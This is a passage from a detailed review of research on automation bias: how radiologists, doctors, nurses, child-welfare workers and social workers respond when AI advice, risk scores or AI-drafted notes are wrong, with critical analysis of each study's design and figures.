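Eye-tracking cameras showed that, in the cases with missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This difference was statistically significant but seems too small to explain why they found so many fewer cancers. Lyell and colleagues describe earlier research in which people made commission errors even after looking at all the information they needed, a pattern known as "looking but not seeing". The same may have happened here, although an average over a whole case doesn't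 show whether a reader's gaze ever reached the tumour.

### Whether heatmaps protect readers

Designers often propose explanations as a remedy. For an image, this is usually a heatmap that highlights the areas that most influenced the AI's output, so that a radiologist can see whether the system responded to a tumour or to something irrelevant.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports a test of how radiologists respond to wrong AI advice, led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

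| When the recommendation was wrong | AI only | AI and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it when it appeared before their own reading | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Changed their own reading to match it when it appeared afterwards | 33.9% | 17.2% |

The heatmaps appear to have halved readers' mistakes, from 36.1% to 17.8%, but there are reasons to doubt that they would do so in a hospital. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last session, when they had already read the same cases twice. The team's adjusted analysis also gives a smaller effect, with the odds of following early wrong advice falling to 0.56 times their previous level. That would reduce the rate from 36.1% to about 24%.

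The third problem is that the researchers created the errors by altering the AI's recommendation after it had been produced, so the heatmap presumably still showed what the AI had responded to. A radiologist might notice the conflict between a high-risk category and a heatmap with nothing suspicious in it. When an AI system makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may convincingly highlight the wrong area. The experiment supports giving clinicians evidence that can contradict the advice, but it is weaker support for heatmaps as a protection against a biased model.

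The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, however, had a heatmap too, and wrong suggestions still misled them. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI in medical education in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* and concluded that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. That fits the earlier experiment on medical questions, in which a score for each reasoning step led people to check fewer sources.

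Expertise may offer more protection when the AI marks a specific spot that the reader can inspect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. Some of the AI's marks were on harmless variations in the vessels. For these scans, inexperienced readers reported nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only about three readers, so these results can't establish that experts are immune. In Pesapane's study, the most experienced radiologists still followed 30% of the wrong recommendations they saw before doing their own reading.

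### Outcomes that contradicted the AI

Radiologists rarely learn right away whether a reading was correct. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would stop believing a wrong AI classification if they saw the outcome after every decision. Their two online experiments included 105 and 118 doctors.

Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels came with no confidence level, accuracy figure or indication of whether anyone had validated the system.

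The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. The correct measure of its effectiveness is the difference between two recovery rates:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no drug})$$

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating on a scale from 0 to 100 was 50. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

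| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Doctors' rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels in both experiments and rated the drug more effective for "high" patients. In the first experiment, if they had treated "low" patients as often as "high" ones, about ten more of the 30 would have received the drug, and about five more would have recovered.

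The doctors' own decisions also made the wrong labels look right. At those treatment rates, a typical doctor in the first experiment would have seen about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover and 14 of the 30 "low" ones, only because the doctor had given the drug to more of the "high" patients. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare treated "high" patients with treated "low" patients and ignore the totals, which is difficult to do from memory.

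That can't explain the second experiment, in which about 21 patients recovered in each group whatever the doctors did. The average numbers for a typical doctor show what the evidence looked like:

| Experiment 2 | Given the drug | Of these, recovered | Not given the drug | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" patients | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| "Low" patients | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

These figures are rounded averages calculated from the published rates. Among the "low" patients, the doctor would have seen 13 out of 19 recover without the drug, about the same rate as with it. Yet the doctors gave the drug an average rating of 47 for this group. They may have focused on the patients who recovered after taking the drug and paid less attention to those who recovered without it. This error would have led them to overrate the drug even without the AI, and the label then increased the overrating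 for the "high" group.

Vinas and colleagues conclude that doctors struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. The second experiment supports that well, but in the first, the doctors' average rating for the "low" group was 51, almost exactly right, so they had evidently learned something. They overrated the drug for the "high" group, where they had left only about three patients untreated and so had little to compare with.

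The experiments don't show that the doctors deferred to the AI because it was an AI. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among internet users who were given a classification not described as coming from AI, so any official-looking label might have a similar effect. The disease was also invented and the doctors had no other information about the patients, so it was sensible to start by following the only guidance available. Vinas and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate bias from reasonable deference. A doctor with a patient's history and test results would have more grounds to disagree.

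In the first experiment, the doctors also rated the AI's reliability, at an average of 3.65 out of 5. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug. Stated trust also predicted reliance poorly in Skitka's flight simulator. Vinas and colleagues suspect that doctors would have given more weight to the outcomes if the system had carried a label such as "experimental", but they did not test one.

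### Correct advice, and advice that clinicians ignore

In all of these experiments, wrong advice was far more common than a hospital would tolerate. Dratsch's and Pesapane's teams each made 30% of suggestions wrong. Half of the alert scenarios in Lyell's study were faulty, and the commercial system in Chen's study missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Researchers use such high error rates because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe enough mistakes. The results can show how clinicians respond to an error, but not how often patients are harmed.

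In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI system. When the output was right, their accuracy on everyday cases rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. When it was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points. This is troubling because a doctor who feels surer is less likely to ask a colleague.

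Liu, Han and colleagues describe a separate diagnostic study, also with 223 participants, in which correct AI support made professionals ten times as likely to make an accurate decision, while incorrect support made them less accurate than they were alone. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, in which case a clinician who is normally right half the time would be right about 91% of the time with correct support.

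Clinicians also reject good advice, which *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion. In Lyell and colleagues' study, students overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios and prescribed the dangerous medicine. The researchers had chosen serious, unambiguous errors, and the students had seen only a handful of alerts. The rate is probably higher on a busy ward, where staff who see dozens of trivial alerts every shift have much better reasons to dismiss the next one without reading it.

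The same group of clinicians can both accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants rejected about one in six correct recommendations and accepted half of the incorrect ones, even though they reported less trust in the incorrect ones.

Test conditions can also change how clinicians read, even without AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than a normal screening clinic would see. Without AI, they found markedly more of the cancers than the original screening readers had, but wrongly flagged many more healthy women. With AI, sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%. Readers who expect cancer evidently look for it differently, which is another reason the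 results of an experiment with 40 cancers in 60 cases can't be used to predict what happens when there are about six in every thousand.

### Breast screening in practice

Randomised trials in ordinary clinics avoid this problem. The largest in breast screening is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), with a full trial population of 105,934 women. It assigned women in the Swedish national programme either to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two readers assess each mammogram. Sánchez describes the trial's three published analyses.

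| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's most relevant result for automation bias is the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a mammogram on which nobody found cancer. If radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the AI had not marked them, some of the women would have developed symptoms before their next screening, and the rate should have risen. It did not rise, and with AI it was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't show that it was better. The readers' workload also fell by 44%.

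Some radiologists in the trial may still have followed the AI into mistakes they would not have made alone. The trial measured the combined effect of the AI's help and the errors it caused, and the help at least offset the errors. This is a strong argument against treating the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% as evidence that AI makes screening dangerous. It does not show that radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes, because they could do badly on every one and still perform better overall if the mistakes were rare enough.

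The gain in sensitivity needs some care as well. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55} \approx 80.5\%$$

Per 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found about 140 more cancers, but there were only about 21 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining 119 may be cancers that would have appeared at a later screening, and finding those early could save lives. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Overdiagnosed cancers raise the sensitivity figure just as dangerous ones do. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38, compared with 48), but the trial was not designed to measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

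MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme and didn't vary how the AI's output was displayed, so it can't show whether confidence scores helped the radiologists. It also can't show how well they would read without the AI after years of using it. Sánchez cites evidence from colonoscopy that gives some cause for concern. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in another study, the rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors started using AI routinely. That study compared two periods and had no control group, so changes in the patients or the clinics could explain some of the decline.

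## Clinicians and wrong advice from language models

A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot, but a doctor checking a language model's fluently written diagnosis has to repeat much of the reasoning. Sánchez thinks this may be why AI improved breast screening and colonoscopy in randomised trials but has done less for doctors working through complicated written cases. Only one trial of such cases, by Goh and colleagues, met his criteria. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who had access to it may have gained so little because they prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions.

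### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

That trial didn't control when the model was wrong, but Qazi and colleagues (2025) did in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each case came with a ChatGPT-4o recommendation, which the physicians could use or ignore. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six.

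| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The reasoning score covers the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The second row is also a score, not a share of correct answers. According to MedPath's copy of the trial registration, the best diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9.

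These averages include three cases in which both groups had the same advice. If the errors did no harm in those, the whole loss fell on the other three:

$$14.0 \times \frac{6}{3} = 28 \text{ points per corrupted case}$$

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so many physicians never saw the errors. If those physicians were unaffected, the ones who consulted it lost roughly 28/0.7 = 40 points per corrupted case. This estimate would be too high if physicians who noticed one error also distrusted the correct recommendations, because some of the loss would have come from the other three cases.

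Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors caused automation bias, but part of the result may have a less alarming explanation. Every group had ChatGPT, so the physicians who got wrong advice on three cases also lacked the right advice that the others had on those cases. Even a physician who spotted and ignored every error would have had less help. Goh's trial suggests that this help might be worth very little. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites newer evidence that doctors may gain more from language models after training in how to use them, and all of Qazi's physicians had that training. The 14 points therefore measure the difference between good and partly bad advice, and it is unknown how much worse the physicians with partly bad advice did than they would have done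 alone.

The training didn't prevent the loss. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether training reduced the loss, because it included no untrained physicians for comparison. With 22 people in each group, the trial was also too small to show reliably which kinds of physician the errors affected most.

### How much the model explains

One proposed safeguard is to have the model show its reasoning. In an early test, described in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) found that a language model's explanations made three experienced doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis. They also found potential errors in 5% to 30% of the model's output, so more agreement was not necessarily an improvement.

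Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ran a much larger experiment. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in:

| Format | What it showed | First diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the diagnosis when it was wrong |
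|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Differential | Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short reason for each | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. In the last column, the lower figure in each range is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation, and the higher figure is for those where the explanation was wrong too. The chain-of-thought format produced no wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation.

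In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed about 30% of the model's wrong diagnoses when they could read its step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they got little or none. The reasoning seems to have made no difference to how many errors they rejected, although the paper concludes that it helps doctors identify and correct them. The advantage of showing the reasoning over the standard format must therefore have come mostly from cases the model got right.

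Some of that advantage came from the model itself. GPT-4 got 16 of 20 diagnoses right when asked to reason step by step, 15 in the standard format and 13 in the differential format. One extra right diagnosis can raise the score of a radiologist who accepts it by up to five points, but the chain-of-thought group beat the standard group by 7.2. The chain-of-thought group still did better when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. They also looked at only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 77.6% on those cases without AI, 89.6% with the standard format, 95.8% with the differential and 94.0% with the chain of thought. GPT-4 must have got most of these cases right for the scores to be so high, so a list of possibilities seems to work as well as a chain of reasoning when the advice is good.

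The list did badly when its first diagnosis was wrong. This is surprising because a list of five diagnoses is itself a kind of uncertainty label, since it shows that the answer could be something else. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Perhaps a ranked list with reasons looks as though someone has already weighed the alternatives.

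The 63–80% figure needs some caution, though. It rests on seven cases, and the corresponding figures for the other formats rest on five and four. The formats failed on different cases, and some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others. A radiologist who reached the same wrong diagnosis independently would also count as having followed the model.

### An assistant that listens to the consultation

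Cusacovich and colleagues found a way to allow for that last problem. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients, played by a language model working from 40 deliberately difficult cases. In some consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o followed the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, with brief reasons and suggestions for what to ask or examine. In the others, the assistant still ran, but the doctors could not see it and had no reference sources.

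The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant visible and 62.3% without it. The doctor's first choice was right in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the assistant visible and 38.8% with it hidden. Doctors who could not see the assistant presumably made the same mistake because the virtual patient's symptoms suggested the same wrong answer to both doctor and software. Seeing the suggestion could therefore account for only the 17-point difference, and even that could be due to chance (p = .09). The margin of error runs from a slight fall in the odds of matching the wrong suggestion to a fivefold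 rise.

This result is too imprecise to reassure a hospital. A rise of 17 points would matter a great deal if it were real, and a study with 13 doctors could easily fail to confirm it. The two sets of consultations may also differ in more than whether the doctor could see the assistant. Its suggestions depended on what the patient had said, and doctors who could see them may have asked different questions, so the cases in which it was wrong may not have been equally hard. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, although the team has published its data and code.

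The hidden assistant is still the most useful idea in these trials, because without it nobody can tell whether a doctor followed a wrong suggestion or would have made the same mistake anyway.

### Drafts that need a signature

An AI scribe gives the doctor a finished draft of the note. These drafts can contain serious errors, as described earlier, so the accuracy of the signed note depends on whether the doctor catches them before signing.

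Trials of diagnostic advice are a poor guide to how doctors handle errors in notes drafted by an AI scribe. A physician in Qazi's trial who never opened ChatGPT was not exposed to its mistakes, but a doctor who signs a draft without reading it puts every mistake on the record. Checking a draft also requires different knowledge. Medical training helps a doctor notice an implausible dose, but she needs her memory of the consultation, or a recording of it, to know that an ECG in the note never took place. Nothing in the draft will prompt her to look for a symptom that the scribe left out.

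*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot reports that fall between advice and a draft, in a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot called PreA interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report with their history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist could read the report but wrote the clinical notes separately. About two thirds of the patients used PreA, either alone or with help from staff. For the rest, the specialist's report gave only the patient's age and sex.

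Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on a PreA report. Their consultations with patients who had used PreA alone lasted 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who had not used it. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

These are conditions in which one might expect doctors to copy what they read. To look for signs of this, Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not. They scored it with the F1 measure, which combines precision $P$ (the share of notes it labelled as PreA notes that really were) and recall $R$ (the share of PreA notes it found):

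$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With two groups of equal size, random guessing would score about 0.5. The classifier's score of 0.57 was no better than chance. The researchers also found no significant difference between the groups in the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt PreA's content directly.

The lack of a detected difference in the notes is good evidence against some kinds of adoption. If doctors had been pasting in PreA's sentences, or ordering many more tests because PreA suggested them, one of these analyses would probably have detected it. This is also the only one of these studies with real patients and ordinary time pressure, so it deserves weight against the simulations.

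The test would almost certainly miss the most important mistake, which is a specialist accepting a wrong diagnosis from PreA. If PreA had suggested a wrong diagnosis for 5% of the 691 patients who used it alone, and specialists had accepted half of those suggestions, about 17 patients would have had a wrong diagnosis because of PreA. But each of their notes would contain an ordinary diagnosis in the specialist's own words, so a classifier that compares whole groups of notes would not detect the errors. To detect them, the researchers would have needed to identify the cases in which PreA was wrong and check what the specialist did.

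The design could also have hidden a wider effect, because the same specialists saw patients with and without PreA reports. If reading the reports changed how a specialist wrote notes in general, the notes for both groups would have changed, reducing the difference between them.

A separate comparison shows how closely the specialists and PreA agreed. Independent raters, who did not know which text was which, compared 576 reports with the notes that followed. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases. Across history, diagnoses and tests, the two disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7%, and in the rest the specialist had written nothing to compare. So when a specialist did record a diagnosis, it agreed with PreA's at least

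$$\frac{66.7}{66.7+5.7} \approx 92\%$$

of the time. PreA may simply have been right, or the specialists may have followed it. The hidden assistant in the Spanish study shows how to separate the two. Some patients could talk to PreA while their specialist saw only age and sex, and the researchers could then measure how often the specialist reached PreA's diagnosis without having read it.

Consultations were more than a minute shorter, which suggests that the doctors relied on the reports for something, most likely the patient's history. If a patient forgot to tell PreA about a medicine and the specialist no longer asked, the note would look normal but omit the medicine.

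### Whether assured wording misleads clinicians

None of these studies held the advice constant and changed only how certain it sounded. Qazi and colleagues changed whether the advice was right, Spitzer and colleagues changed how much of the reasoning it included, and Cusacovich and colleagues changed whether the doctor could see it. In an October 2026 review, Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely among clinicians, but found no study that tested this directly.

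His search could have missed one, because it ended on 20 August 2026, he selected the studies alone, and he did not accept preprints as evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, comes close. It reports a trial much like Qazi's. In the preprint's trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were corrupted. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average judgement of three other models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

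This is some of the best evidence that an uncertainty label can help clinicians as well as the public. But the label was beside the text, and the recommendations themselves presumably read just as smoothly in both groups. A single overall score also doesn't show whether the label led physicians to reject good advice.

Sánchez describes another experiment, in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Clinicians may therefore respond to a confident language model much as they would to a confident colleague, which would make the older research on human advisers relevant. This is an inference, because the experiment varied the stated source of the advice but not how confident it sounded.

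A direct test of how wording affects physicians would not be hard to design. All the physicians would see the same right and wrong diagnoses with the same supporting reasons, but the wording would be settled for one group and tentative for another. A third group would see hedges only where the model had low confidence. No one has run this test yet, so the evidence on wording comes from lay people.

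### From lay readers to professionals

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers the best comparison of the two groups. In its first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They had help with either their first or their second judgment from an AI system that was right on 10 of 12 images. Some participants saw only the system's prediction and confidence. Others saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

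| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 63% |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | 61% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, in the same way as the 75% threshold for Kim and colleagues' experiment. The written explanation did the most harm and the most good, in nearly the same proportion as the other formats. It made people follow the AI more without making them better at telling when they should. The researchers also say that their prompt may have given the explanations a confident tone, which could be part of the cause, but they did not vary the tone.

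In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, using advice that was right about 79% of the time. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes clinical experience as a "firewall". Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians "caught AI errors".

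That claim is much weaker given that the physicians, without AI, named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. Each physician saw wrong advice on about 2.5 of 12 cases and, at that rate, would have got about 0.3 of them right alone, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would look entirely resilient, since accuracy would be zero before and after.

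Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. The gain was 8.1 points smaller with a written explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .27).

The comparison with 320 medical students is fairer, because they did the same task as the physicians. A larger share of the students were "deferential", which the researchers define as giving right answers only when the AI was right. This supports the idea that expertise protects against wrong advice, but the definition is flawed because, on a task with hundreds of possible answers, someone who knows little dermatology will usually be wrong when the AI is wrong, whether or not they follow it. Even by this measure, expertise did not protect the physicians completely, since their deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when they saw a written explanation before making their own diagnosis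 than when they saw it after.

The lay experiments on wording probably apply to clinicians in some respects more than others. Doctors have no special training in what a chatbot means by "likely", so they should also vary widely in how they read such words. A hedge may affect their decisions less, because a doctor who already suspects a urinary infection has her own reasons for believing it, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants knew little about the medical questions they were answering. A hedge could also help a doctor more, since she can order tests and examine the patient once she starts to doubt.

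When a nurse reads a summary of a carer's notes, her training helps her judge whether an infection is plausible, but not whether the carer wrote "infection" or "maybe an infection". If she reads only the summary, she knows no more about what the notes said than a member of the public would. Experiments on lay people may therefore be a better guide to how well professionals can judge what the notes said than any trial of diagnostic skill.

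## Nursing, social care and members of the public

A radiologist who doubts an AI system's advice can check the image on her screen, but a nurse who doubts a summary has to find the original notes. Staff in nursing and social care also get little feedback on the software's mistakes, because nobody may ever find out whether a resident had an infection or whether a child would have been safe at home. The night shift, a new social worker or a court may rely on a record without having met the person who wrote it. A carer may doubt an entry but have no authority to order a test. The person the note describes could often correct it quickly, but may not see it for years, if ever.

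### Alerts in nursing and home care

An alert from a bed sensor or fall detector usually arrives while the nurse is doing something else. Its wording needs care because most alerts about rare events are false, even from fairly accurate software. Suppose that residents are becoming seriously ill on 10 of every 1,000 nights of monitoring. The software raises an alert on 9 of those 10 nights and on 5% of the other 990. The share of alerts that are right is then

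$$\frac{9}{9+49.5} \approx 15\%$$

With these invented figures, the message "Deterioration detected" would be false about 85% of the time. The message "Awake eight times, usually two: please look in" reports only what the sensor counted, so it would be true whenever the sensor was working.

In a care home, someone can check on the resident within minutes of an alert. If the sensor is in a private house, the alert may go to a daughter who lives an hour away. Each false alarm takes up an evening, so she has a stronger reason than care home staff to start ignoring the alerts. "Deterioration detected" also doesn't help her decide whether to phone, drive over or call an ambulance.

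This case for the plainer wording rests on arithmetic rather than a test with nurses. The pilot study described earlier, mostly of nurses, used recommendations about written cases, so it can't show how staff would respond to different alerts during a shift. Evidence from child protection is closer to that situation because it covers trained staff responding to real flags at work.

### Child-welfare scores that were wrong

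Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a computer's risk score when it was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 referrals to the hotline. A worker decided whether to "screen in" each referral, which meant sending someone to investigate the family.

In August 2016, the county gave the workers a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 based on the risk that a child would be removed from home or become the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool also labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

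A fault then caused some database queries to return zero for items in a family's history. Most of the scores on the workers' screens were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the worker had seen and done:

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
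| "Mandatory" label shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, when the true score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, other cases | About 30% |

Workers took some account of the tool. Once they had it, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the "mandatory" label, compared with 58% of similar cases before. But when a fault hid most of a family's risk, they were about as likely to investigate as when the tool showed the risk correctly.

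The workers also knew what the caller had reported and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, although they could not vary any of these conditions. They also suggest that if the tool had shown a digest of the family's history beside the score, workers might have trusted it and stopped opening the records, and an AI summary is this kind of digest.

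Workers could have produced these results without noticing any mistakes. Suppose a worker gives equal weight to the score and to her own reading of the file. Two families both score 12, but from their files she would rate the first 18 and the second 12. Her combined judgement is 15 for the first family and 12 for the second, so she is more likely to investigate the first, even though she doesn't suspect that its score is wrong. The outcome for the child is the same as if she had spotted the error, but the difference matters to anyone designing a similar system, because the protection may come from staff reading the file for every case rather than from their skill at spotting wrong scores.

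Workers coped less well with scores that were too high. They were clearly less likely to investigate after an inflated score than after a correct one only in the highest band. Even there, they investigated 57% of the families labelled "mandatory" by mistake, though they might have investigated many of those anyway. The researchers had no comparison because they could not recreate the fault for calls before August 2016. The agency also seems to have investigated as many cases as its staff could handle, about 45% throughout, so workers would have had to turn down some flagged cases whatever they thought of the tool.

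"Wrong" here means different from the score the model should have produced, and even that score could be inaccurate for a family. Later outcomes still support the workers' judgment. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11–15, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

### AI-drafted notes in social work

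Social workers write a great deal. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, says that they spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they support, and that 85 UK councils were using one AI transcription tool in 2025. Such tools record a conversation and draft the official note, as AI scribes do for doctors.

Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that interviewed 39 people about the tools. Most were social workers, and the rest were council managers and experts from universities and industry. CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, reports that the interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025 and involved 17 councils in England and Scotland.

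Many interviewees were enthusiastic, and some said they could keep normal working hours for the first time in years. They also described serious errors. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a CELCIS webinar on children's care, the Institute's researcher Oliver Bruff described a draft that included symptoms of suicidal ideation nobody had mentioned. The social worker noticed and removed them before filing the note. Other drafts had the wrong names, or focused on the weather or a pet instead of something more important, the child's distress at their parents' arguments.

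These are errors in what the software wrote, and in the case of the invented suicidal ideation, a social worker did not believe it. Evidence that anyone accepted such an error is weaker. No interviewee told the Institute that mistakes had stayed in their own records, but some said they had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. People can report only the errors they notice, so interviews will always make the speaker's own checking look good, and they can't show how many errors remain in council records.

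Accepting a wrong draft also doesn't prove that the social worker believed it. Some interviewees checked every line, and a few of them saved no time. Others skimmed the draft for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. Someone who pastes a note without reading it properly has relied on the software, but may have no opinion about whether the note is right.

Someone who later reads an AI-drafted note can't see how carefully it was checked. Suppose one draft in ten contains a serious error. A careful social worker who catches nine errors in ten would file one bad note in a hundred, while a hurried one who catches three in ten would file seven. Both would sign off their notes in the same way, and a police officer or judge could reasonably assume that a professional had confirmed the contents. CELCIS's webinar raised this problem for court cases, where it is unclear how much weight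 an AI-drafted record should have.

Good editing can hide the fact that AI drafted a note. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that staff must edit and take responsibility for every note. Managers then check that the notes are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. This is probably better for adults who ask to read their childhood files, but a later reader might have looked more closely at an odd detail if they could tell that AI had drafted the note.

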